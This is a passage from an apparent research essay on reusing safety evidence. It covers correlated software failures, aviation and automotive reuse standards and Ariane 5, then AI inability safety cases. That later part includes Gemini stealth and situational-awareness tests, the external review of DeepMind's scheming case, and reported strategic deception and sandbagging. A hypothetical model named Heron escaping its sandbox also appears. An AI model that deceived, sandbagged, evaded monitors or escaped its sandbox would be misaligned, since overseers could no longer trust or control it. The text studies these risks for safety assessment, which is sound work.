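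Without the tests, a verification pass still raises confidence overall, because it rules out many poor programs written to a correct specification. Once the tests have ruled those programs out, the pass mainly adds doubt about the specification. Littlewood and Wright's explanation puts more weight on the tests, which raise suspicion of the oracle and therefore of the specification. By their own figures, though, the tests raise doubt about the specification only from 0.034% to 0.042%, and most of the added doubt comes from the verification pass.

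Favorable evidence in a single leg can also lower confidence. In another of their examples, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a clean record suggests that the oracle is missing failures. Doubt about the oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%.

Some of the beliefs in the verification example seem unrealistic to Littlewood and Wright, such as near certainty at the start that the specification is correct. Their results do not show whether the effect occurs when real experts judge real systems, and they found no case in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowered confidence. The assumption that anything passes against a wrong specification probably exaggerates the effect. Still, the reasoning applies wherever a broken check would produce the same result as a safe system, so it is worth finding out whether a test can catch a bad system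 before citing a perfect record on it.

### Programs written separately that fail together

Much of the scepticism about independence comes from experience with redundant software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a thousand runs and the failures are independent, any given pair will fail together once in a million runs.

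*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random tests and compared the 241 results each version produced per test with those of a program they trusted.

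Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once on two of those tests.

Programmers at different universities still made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles themselves, which can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the angle between them either zero or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge rather than the specification, because its ambiguities had already been found and corrected in an earlier project. About half of the faults they found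 involved two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other applications, and said that N-version programming could still work, though less well than if the versions failed independently. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability, and that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

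### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. They imagine the population of programmers who might have written the program. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of them whose programs would fail on it, so θ measures how difficult the input is. If two programmers are picked at random, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)², so the failures are independent on any one input.

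But nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. For a random input X, this gives the formula in the form used by Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*:

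P(both fail) = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X))

The squared average is the joint failure rate we would expect if failures were independent, and the variance is how much the true rate exceeds it. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose that nobody fails on 90% of inputs, and that 10% of programmers fail on each of the rest. The average failure rate is 1%, so if failures were independent, two programmers would both fail on one input in 10,000. In fact, 10% of inputs are hard and each programmer has a 10% chance of failing on them, so both fail on 10% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 1,000.

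The same formula explains the results of the two flawed tests in the previous section if we replace inputs with unsafe models and failing with passing a test. The square of the average pass rate (9%) plus the variance (12.25%) equals the 21.25% of unsafe models that passed both tests. Two teams could get this result even if they built their tests without any contact, because some unsafe models are hard for everyone to catch.

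Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different languages or testing techniques. Each method has its own difficulty function. Popov and Littlewood give the chance of a joint failure as the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance of the difficulties. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than they would be under independence. Choosing a method because it is strong where the existing one is weak is therefore better than relying on separate teams happening to differ.

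In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to agents from several companies and had them write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 115 times. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from most of the agents.

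Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of such groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and any two better ones could outvote it. Voting could not remove a mistake that two of the three shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

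Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems. A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, and a majority vote among five programs raised this to 91%. That gain was only 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. None of the twelve models was among the strongest of 2026, but Ron and colleagues found the same pattern with newer ones.

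### Joint requirements and backups

Dependence between two claims does not always weaken a safety case. The case may need both claims to be true, or only one, with the other as a backup. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of being true. Depending on how their failures are related, the chance that both hold is between 80% and 90%, and the chance that both fail is between 0% and 10%.

| | Never fail together | Independent | Always fail together |
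|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that both claims hold | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| Chance that both claims fail | 0% | 1% | 10% |

If the case needs both claims, an assessor who assumes they are independent gets an 81% chance that the case holds. The true chance cannot be much lower, and it is higher if the claims tend to fail together. Either failure alone defeats the case, so the case fails less often when the two failures coincide.

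When either of two claims is enough to support a safety case, the case fails only if both claims fail. If each claim is 90% likely to hold, the chance that both fail is 1% if they are independent, but could be as high as 10% if they are not. Adding more backups widens this gap. With three such claims, the chance that all fail is 0.1% if they are independent, but could still be as high as 10% if they are not.

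Real safety systems have depended on this kind of multiplication. The protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England was allowed to fail on at most one in ten million demands. According to Littlewood, the target was at first one in 10,000 for the main system, which ran on software, and one in 1,000 for a hardwired backup. Regulators did not trust the software enough to accept its figure, and eventually licensed the station with the two figures swapped. The product is one in ten million either way, but multiplying is valid only if the systems fail independently. If nothing were known about how their failures were related, both could fail together on as many as one in 10,000 demands, a thousand times the target. Using hardwired circuits for the backup made a shared fault less likely. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, by contrast, the main and backup guidance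 computers ran the same software and failed for the same reason.

The distinction matters when a developer reuses evidence. Two claims in Heron's safety case rest on its test report, one about breaking into companies and the other about breaking out of the developer's systems. The cut-off undermines both at once, but if the case needs both, losing either one would have been enough to make it fail.

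Now suppose the developer argues that Heron cannot escape from its sandbox, the closed environment where it runs, and adds as a backup that even if it did, it could not break into the rest of the company's network. If both claims rest on the same report, the backup is likely to fail just when it is needed. The backup should rest on evidence that would still hold if the cut-off were discovered, such as a test in which human experts try to break into the network from the sandbox.

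## What does safety engineering require before evidence is reused?

Aircraft and car makers routinely reuse software, along with the tests and reviews that showed it was fit for its first use. Regulators allow this on conditions that follow from what a safety argument claims. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues explain in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* that Britain's Defence Standard 00-56 requires a structured argument that a system is safe for a defined purpose within a defined environment. If either changes, the developer must make the argument again, even if the system is unchanged.

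### Reusable software in aircraft

Developers of civil aircraft software generally follow DO-178C, a standard that sets objectives for planning, writing and checking code. More critical software has to meet more objectives. The previous edition, DO-178B, set 66 objectives for the most critical software. A developer earns "credit" for an objective by producing evidence that the software meets it.

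The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) explains how several makers of aircraft equipment can use the same evidence for a component they all buy, such as an operating system. For each DO-178B objective, the supplier states whether it wants full, partial or no credit, what it assumes about how customers will use the component, which documents support the credit, and what work is left for the customer. Full credit means the customer has nothing left to do. If any work remains, the credit is only partial, even if the supplier has fully specified that work.

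Customers have to confirm that the supplier's assumptions hold in their own system. For instance, a supplier might assume that customers will keep the same compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) and settings. A customer who changes the compiler can't claim credit for the objectives that depended on the original one. Customers also have to check whatever depends on the surrounding hardware and software, such as how long the component takes to run and how it exchanges data with other programs.

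Once the FAA has certified a product that contains the component, it sends the supplier an acceptance letter that later customers can use. The letter states that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other. If anyone changes the component, the letter no longer applies, and they have to analyse what the change could affect, repeat the relevant checks and get the new version accepted as part of another project.

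The supplier must keep a list of everyone who uses the component, and customers must report any problems they find in service. If the FAA issues an airworthiness directive (an order to correct a safety problem) for one system containing the component, the component may lose its reusable status everywhere. An AI developer could keep a similar list for each test report. If someone discovered the thirty-second cut-off in Heron's tests, the developer could use the list to find which claims to reopen.

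The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) gives a separate procedure for software that the agency approved under older editions of the standard. The developer first checks the software's past use for safety problems that could matter in the new installation, then checks that the original approval was strict enough. For example, software approved at Level 2 under DO-178A is acceptable for today's levels B, C and D, but not for level A, the most critical. If the history and the level are both acceptable and the software needs no changes, the original approval can support the new one. Evidence that is relevant to a new use can therefore still be too weak for it, because a failure there would do more harm.

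### When a good record counts as evidence

When the original development records are missing, a developer may want to rely on years of trouble-free use instead. According to *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), DO-178B requires the record of that use to cover an unbroken period in which the software ran in a known environment and someone recorded its failures. Years without failure reports don't count if nobody was collecting them. Whether the record is acceptable also depends on how well the developer controlled versions of the software, how stable the software was, how relevant the old environment is to the new one, and what effect any modifications had.

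DO-178C has more detailed criteria, which Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016) compare with those of other standards in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*. The developer must show that past use exercised the software in all its operating modes and with the relevant combinations of inputs. Any code that was switched off during that period must stay off in the new system. DO-278A, a related standard for ground-based air traffic systems, requires the developer either to show that the new environment will block any abnormal inputs that the old one blocked, or to test the software on them.

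Standards differ on how long the record has to be. A European guideline for air traffic software, ED-153, asks for at least a year, or 8,760 hours, without a failure at its second most demanding level. At the most demanding level it doesn't accept service history at all. A simple calculation shows why a year is not enough there. If the software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of no failures in t hours is

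P(no failures) = e^(−λt)

The 99% upper confidence bound on the failure rate λ is the rate at which software would have only a 1% chance of running for t hours without failing, which gives λ = 4.6 / t. For a year without failures, t is 8,760 hours and the bound is about one failure in 1,900 hours. A perfect year therefore supports only the claim that the software fails less than once every eleven weeks or so, assuming future use resembles past use.

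Under DO-178C, the amount of service history required also depends on what other evidence the developer has for the same objective. A developer who has tested the software may need fewer hours of service. This makes sense if the tests cover something the service history missed, but if both left out the same operating conditions, the required hours fall even though the tests don't fill that gap.

Mutuel and colleagues turned the criteria into decision diagrams for developers and regulators, and found that most paths through them ended with the service history being unusable. One reason is that airlines rarely record enough detail about each failure and the conditions in which it happened. Anyone who wants to use service history as evidence later therefore has to decide what to log at the start.

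### Components made for an unknown car

A supplier of computer chips for cars often doesn't know which cars will use them. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, lets the supplier develop such a chip as a "safety element out of context". According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier makes justified assumptions about the car and derives the chip's safety requirements from those assumptions.

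Suppose a chip signals an error whenever it detects a fault in itself, and its supplier assumes the car will cut power to the motor within 20 milliseconds of the signal. The supplier designs and tests the chip on that assumption and tells the carmaker about it. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chip maker Microchip's safety documentation, requires someone to verify every such assumption of use. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, says the component comes with a safety manual that lists its constraints and the work needed to integrate it.

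If the carmaker finds that its car takes 50 milliseconds, it has to analyse the effect of the difference. According to the engineering company Embitel, it can then accept the difference if the car still meets its safety goals, change the design of the car or its safety concept, or have the supplier change the component. It can't rely on the supplier's test results alone, because they concern a faster car.

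ISO 26262 also allows a "proven in use" argument, based on a component's record in vehicles already on the road. The worked example in the standard's guidelines (ISO, 2012) first defines the candidate component, then analyses what has changed and sets target values for the record to meet. This order is sensible because a failure rate means little until the developer knows which version of the component produced it and how that version differs from the one going into the new car.

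Modular safety cases extend the same idea to whole arguments. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. Its supplier guarantees that the report is correct as long as the component's input data are free of certain errors. This assumption becomes a demand on whichever component supplies the data, which has its own safety case with its own guarantees and assumptions. The manufacturer of the whole machine has to check that every demand matches a guarantee.

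Some of the assumptions can't be met by any other component. If the detector uses an infrared camera, for example, workers have to look warm to the camera whatever they are wearing. The manufacturer may have to turn this into a restriction on use, such as a clothing rule, that the company operating the machine has to enforce. Adler and Klaes also warn that safety functions that interpret their surroundings, as many AI systems do, depend on many unstated assumptions about where and how people will use them. The modular method works only for assumptions that someone has written down.

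Matching guarantees to demands also doesn't show whether two modules will fail together. Suppose the machine has a second infrared detector from another supplier. Both suppliers may have sound safety cases, and the manufacturer may have checked every assumption against the workers' summer uniform. If the workers switch to insulated jackets, both detectors could miss the same person. To find this weakness, the manufacturer has to compare the two modules' assumptions with each other, as well as with conditions in the factory.

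### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded less than 40 seconds after engine ignition began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the failure to software kept from the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4 (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement so that the main computer can steer. Its alignment function calibrated the sensors before lift-off and served no purpose afterwards. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers left it in, presumably because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

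During the flight, the alignment function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The designers had found seven variables that might exceed such limits and protected four. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They had reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true of this variable on Ariane 4. On Ariane 5, horizontal velocity built up five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large to convert.

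The designers had specified that the computer should shut down after any such error, because they expected errors to come from random hardware faults, which a backup can handle. But the backup had the same hardware and software and was processing data from the same flight, so it had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the steering computer read as flight data. The steering computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke apart.

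Here one false assumption made the Ariane 4 record irrelevant to this fault and also disabled both units. The number could not reach the limit on Ariane 4's trajectory, so an Ariane 4 flight would have gone equally well whether or not the software could handle Ariane 5's trajectory. A successful Ariane 4 flight was therefore no evidence about this fault. Its likelihood ratio under Bayes' rule was 1, and the ratio would still have been 1 after a hundred more successful flights.

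The record was one of several reasons for trusting the unit. Its supplier had tested it rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need. The project also ran many simulations of complete flights, and reviewers from all the major partners examined the design. But the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit on it. The flight simulations did use the trajectory, but they replaced the real units with software models. Engineers had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly on the grounds that the supplier's tests had already qualified them. They used the result of one test as a reason not to run another, so neither the supplier's tests nor the simulations checked the real unit on Ariane 5's trajectory.

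The board accepted valid technical arguments for using models, but saw a definite risk in assuming that the units' own tests or their use on Ariane 4 had validated them. A ground test that fed the unit simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault. After the accident, a simulation with the actual trajectory reproduced it.

Reviewers had little chance of catching the mistake because the source code contained no direct reference to a justification for leaving the three variables unprotected, and the volume of documentation made the decision hard for outsiders to find. The board recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software and its supporting documents, and checking each one against the restrictions on using the equipment. It also asked for reviewers from outside the project to judge the substance of the arguments rather than check that the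 verification had been done.

### Six conditions for a reused item

The rules in aviation and the car industry differ in detail but share enough to give a general test. An item of evidence transfers to a new claim if it concerns the same system and configuration, the operating conditions are the same, the result bears on the new claim, its coverage is adequate, its source is reliable, and someone has rechecked its assumptions. Three of these conditions correspond to factors that Menon, Hawkins and McDermid use to judge assurance. Scope is how much of the new claim the item addresses, coverage is how thoroughly it examines that part, and trustworthiness is whether the people, tools and procedures behind it were good enough to rely on.

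The table applies the conditions to Ariane 5 and to the use of Heron's original test report to support the claim that Heron could not break out of its developer's systems.

| Condition | Ariane 4 record, used for Ariane 5 | Heron's break-in tests, used for breaking out |
|---|---|---|
| Same system and configuration | Yes, very nearly | Same model, but perhaps with different tools |
| Same operating conditions | No, velocity built up five times as fast | No, Heron would start inside, perhaps with passwords |
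| Result bears on the new claim | Only for the part of the flight that was alike | Partly, since some of the skills are the same |
| Adequate coverage | No flight had reached the new velocities | No test began inside a network |
| Reliable source | Yes | Doubtful, because of the thirty-second cut-off |
| Assumptions checked again | No | Not yet |

Averaging the answers would be a mistake, because one bad mismatch can make the evidence worthless for the new claim, however good it is otherwise. Ariane's guidance unit did well on two conditions that are easy to check, the identity of the system and the quality of its record, so a reviewer who averaged the marks for each condition might have approved it.

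An item that fails a condition doesn't always have to be discarded, though. The FAA's partial credit is a good model, since what the evidence establishes still counts and someone is assigned the remaining work. Heron's developer could keep the report as evidence of how well the model attacks a network from outside, and run a smaller test that starts inside, with the passwords Heron would have and without the cut-off. That would probably cost less than repeating all hundred attempts, and a reviewer would learn much more about the claim from it.

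### When someone is trying to cause the failure

Most of these rules assume that failures are accidental, but an attacker may try to cause one. Security-informed safety is the practice of treating deliberate attacks as possible causes of accidents, on the view that a system can't be safe if an attacker can easily make it dangerous.

Much of a safety analysis is useful for security too. If engineers have worked out that a false velocity reading would make a rocket break up, the conclusion holds whether the reading comes from a faulty sensor or an intruder. The FAA expects developers of reusable components to test them on out-of-range and unexpected inputs, which attackers also commonly use. A barrier that stops one program from corrupting another's memory can contain both faults and intruders, though engineers need to check that an intruder can't switch it off. A proof that a program behaves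 correctly on every possible input holds no matter who chooses the input, as long as nobody has altered the program.

Results based on probability are much less likely to transfer. The 4,603 successful demands that gave 99% confidence in a protection system were evidence only about demands like those in the tests. Suppose a program fails on one input in 10,000. In ordinary use, that is also its chance of failing on each demand, but an attacker who finds one of the bad inputs can send it every time. The failure rate in testing indicates how long a random search for such an input might take, but is little help in predicting what happens once someone has found it.

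Backups lose some of their value in the same way. In the earlier example, where 10% of inputs were hard, two separately written programs both failed on about one random input in 1,000. An attacker who sends only hard inputs raises this to one in 100. If the attacker can practise on copies of both programs, even the higher rate stops mattering, because the attacker can find one input that defeats both and reuse it at will. An attacker can also prepare a separate attack on each of two safeguards, making them fail together even if they never do so by accident. Multiplying their accident rates does not estimate how likely this is.

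An adversary can also deliberately make an assumption false. The infrared detector's safety case assumes that people look warm to the camera. Workers have no reason to defeat the detector, so a clothing rule may be enough to keep that assumption true for them, but a thief could wear an insulated suit to hide body heat. The detector's excellent record with workers would then be irrelevant, even though the camera, the factory and the lighting had not changed.

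Security evidence can also go out of date without any change to the system. When someone publishes a flaw in an aircraft operating system, attackers know more than they did when the supplier tested it. If the supplier repairs the flaw, the component changes, and under the FAA's rules its acceptance letter no longer covers it. The supplier then has to analyse the repair and get the component accepted again. If the supplier leaves the flaw alone, the letter stays valid, but the evidence behind it assumes that the aircraft is running the software the supplier tested, and an attacker may now be able to alter that software.

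## What can capability evaluations show about alignment?

A model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whether or not it is aligned. This is the basis of the inability argument, which Goemans and colleagues call the simplest and best understood argument that a system will not behave harmfully. They add that developers of current systems largely rely on it, sometimes without saying so. With this argument, a developer can answer a worry about alignment using capability tests, which it usually already has.

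Capability results can stand in for alignment evidence because of a simple inequality. If a model will cause a given catastrophe only if it is both misaligned and able to cause it, then

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(misaligned and able) ≤ P(able)

If tests show that a model has at most a 1% chance of being able to cause a particular harm, the risk that it will do so is at most 1%, even if the developer is certain that the model is misaligned. But if a later model has a 95% chance of being able to cause that harm, the same reasoning shows only that the risk is at most 95%. To show that the risk is lower, the developer needs evidence about the model's aims or the safeguards around it.

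The old capability results can't provide evidence about aims. A weak model with good aims will fail a hacking test about as often as a weak model with bad aims, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the claim that the model is aligned. Success doesn't show bad aims either, since testers usually tell the model to do the harmful task.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) turns the inability argument into policy. If a model reaches none of the capability levels on Google's list, Google treats its risk as acceptable, on the grounds that it should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to serious harm. One level covers stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) and situational awareness (the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting the model runs in). Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically assesses the risk from misalignment,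 and may consider the model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as the defences against it. It makes sense to start collecting evidence about propensities well before then, because a developer that waits will have none when the inability argument stops working.

Sometimes the evidence about propensities is unfavourable. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that this might affect users, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* ran Gemini models through simulated work and found misbehaviour in 2–3% of scenarios, and in up to 8% with an automated auditor set up to look for failures.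 With results like these, the case against severe harm depends heavily on the capability tests being right.

### The case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The safety case concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. Its top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned".

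The argument has two branches. In the first, Phuong and colleagues argue that a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm by sabotaging the company's code, research or decisions. They set the stealth threshold this high because oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the situational awareness requirement, they cite earlier writing on how a model might deceive its overseers.

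In the second branch, they argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two abilities, and support this with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent that has to resolve as many tickets as possible. It can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so the best score goes to a model that works out when it can cheat. In one awareness test, a setting in the model's own configuration file limits how much text it can write at a time, and its task requires more. To succeed, the model has to notice the limit and change the setting.

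Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on most of these tests. Google later ran them on Gemini 3 Pro and found broadly similar performance: it solved three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Not all the stealth results were reassuring, however, since models tested on steering a person towards a bad decision succeeded without detection 35–56% of the time.

These tests all measure ability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' testing, notes that Google's tests focus on capabilities and not propensities. An inability argument doesn't need evidence about propensities, but nobody can later cite the same results as evidence that Gemini was well-intentioned.

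### What the outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) reports the results of a review by a team of six, each working about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. The team used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby. Bloomfield is also a co-author of the paper.

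For each claim, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A likelihood ratio expresses this as a number, but the reviewers answered in words. They thought numbers would be too subjective, partly because the items of evidence overlapped.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on these tasks | Moderate |
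| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the kind of awareness these tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The support drops from moderate to weak when the argument moves from the tests to actual use, which is where reused evidence usually has problems. A deployed model works with prompts, memory, tools, monitors and people, and these can supply abilities that the model lacks. It doesn't need to work out where it is running if an engineer has pasted the network documentation into its prompt. A series of harmless-looking actions may also escape notice even if none of them is especially stealthy. Barrett and colleagues model the deployed system as eleven components and say that the tests covered only one, the language model itself. This seems slightly overstated, since they also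 say the awareness tests ran the model as an agent on a Linux computer with access to its own configuration. But Google's staff would not necessarily use that agent, and most of the tests lasted a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up over weeks.

The reviewers also found that the evidence is much less varied than one would expect from the number of tests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model notices that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and getting information from logs. The reviewers estimated that there are about three distinct tests.

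Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that a model with basic situational awareness would still fail each test 30% of the time, and that a model without it would always fail. The likelihood ratio for the claim that a model lacks awareness would be 1 / 0.3¹¹, or about 560,000, if it failed eleven independent tests, and 1 / 0.3³, or about 37, if it failed three. Starting from even odds, the chance that the model is aware would be about two in a million after eleven failures and one in 38 after three. Even 37 is too high if the failures have a common cause. The reviewers point out that a model could fail any of these tests because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, regardless of how well it understands its situation.

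The stealth tests are more varied, but Barrett and colleagues judged them "less independent than the raw count suggests" and thought only two provided meaningful support.

| Stealth test | Reviewers' view of it as evidence |
|---|---|
| Covering its tracks | Useful, because the model has to complete a whole cover-up |
| Evading a classifier | Useful, because the model has to get past an active monitor |
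| Strategic rule-breaking (the support tickets) | Limited, because weak planning could also explain failure |
| Oversight pattern | Weak, because other explanations fit about as well |
| Decision sabotage | Weak, because it measures persuasion more than stealth |

The paper is not entirely consistent about the last two tests, treating their results as barely informative in one appendix and as weak evidence against Google DeepMind's claim in another. Either way, the five tests provide about as much support as two would.

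Dependence between the two sets of tests matters even more. The second branch needs only one of its two inability claims to be true, so the other is a backup, but it adds little if both can fail for the same reason. The reviewers warn that in both sets of tests the model may have underperformed on purpose, recognised that it was being tested, or needed better prompting and software to show what it could do. Any of these could make a capable model look weak at both stealth and awareness.

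The reviewers recommend arguing that the model lacks both abilities, because they think a model with only one could still cause severe harm. For instance, it might persuade staff to relax their oversight without hiding anything. Arguing that the model lacks both would remove the reliance on a backup, but the case would be harder to establish and would fail as soon as a model gained either ability.

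None of this helps if the first branch is wrong. The reviewers found that the cited literature supports the importance of situational awareness but doesn't show that "basic" awareness is the right threshold. For stealth, they offer two counterexamples in which a single change got through ordinary oversight. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

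The CrowdStrike example is stronger, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold for severe financial harm. The reviewers set that threshold because Google DeepMind had not defined the term. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show how much stealth a saboteur needs, since someone who means to cause damage may have to hide preparations that an honest mistake doesn't involve. But they do show that a single accepted change can be enough to cause severe harm, which makes the comparison with human employees look much less reliable.

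Google DeepMind clarified the intended top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the paper includes no formal reply. Google DeepMind had already noted ten of the twenty defeaters that the reviewers list, including the possibility of sandbagging, the small number of human test-takers used for comparison, and the possibility that an AI would get weaker oversight than a person. Phuong and colleagues still expected their case to hold in the near future. The reviewers object that Phuong and colleagues did not estimate these remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

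The reviewers could not tell whether the case had influenced the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only research. The answer affects how harsh their verdict should sound. As research, the case is unusually clear about its structure and weak points, and the reviewers praise it for that. But they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, and its support for the claims about deployment is too weak to meet that standard.

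### Abilities the developer is trying to improve

AI developers who make an inability argument are also trying to improve many of the abilities that the safety case needs to stay low. An aircraft maker who argues that a part will never overheat is not usually also trying to make it hotter. Barrett and colleagues point out that customers want situational awareness because it helps a model work on its own. Stealth depends partly on creativity and planning, and deception on understanding what other people believe, all of which are useful in ordinary work.

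The inability argument can be sound on the day of the test, but it goes out of date faster than most safety evidence, and commercial success speeds this up. Phuong and colleagues limited their case to immediate successors within four months. The reviewers also wanted the limit to depend on something measurable, with a statement of what behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

Google DeepMind tries to deal with this by setting an alert threshold below each critical level of capability. According to the model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. It therefore applies the result to later models, using the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level as a safety margin. This works only if capabilities improve between rounds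 by less than that margin.

The awareness tests show how quickly that can change. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven tests. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost 100% of the time on three tests that no earlier model had solved consistently, including the one with the limit on text length. Google DeepMind still placed the model below the alert threshold, because its results on other tests were inconsistent and its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's.

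These results also complicate the reviewers' count. If all nine tests check one ability, we might expect a model that masters three of them to do well on most of the rest. The other tests may be harder versions of the same problem, or they may have less in common than their descriptions suggest. A developer could find out by testing many models and checking whether those that pass one test usually pass the others. That would be better evidence of whether the tests are independent than counting them or comparing their tasks.

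As awareness improves, the safety case for Gemini comes to depend only on the model's lack of stealth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has dangerous stealth and an independent 10% chance that it has enough awareness. The chance that it has both is 1%. Once it is certain to have enough awareness, that chance rises to 10%, although the stealth results have not changed. A reviewer who reads only the stealth section of the new safety case would see no reason for concern.

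### When a low score is the good result

Developers report many of the same capability scores to customers as signs of quality. A safety case can also depend on a model being good at something, such as understanding the rules it is supposed to follow. The same score may therefore have to be low enough to support one claim and high enough to support another.

Suppose Heron scores 60 out of 100 on a test of carrying out complicated instructions on an office network. The safety case cites the score as evidence for two claims. The first is that Heron couldn't plan an escape from the developer's systems, because experts think that would require a score of at least 65. The second is that Heron understands its security instructions well enough to follow them, which experts think requires at least 55. The score appears to support both claims.

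Now suppose the test could be wrong by 10 points in either direction. For the claim about escape, the cautious assumption is that Heron's true score is 70, which is too high. For the claim about instructions, the cautious assumption is 50, which is too low. Neither claim is secure. With c as the score needed for competence, d as the score at which danger begins, s as the measured score and e as the possible error, both claims hold only if

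s − e ≥ c and s + e < d

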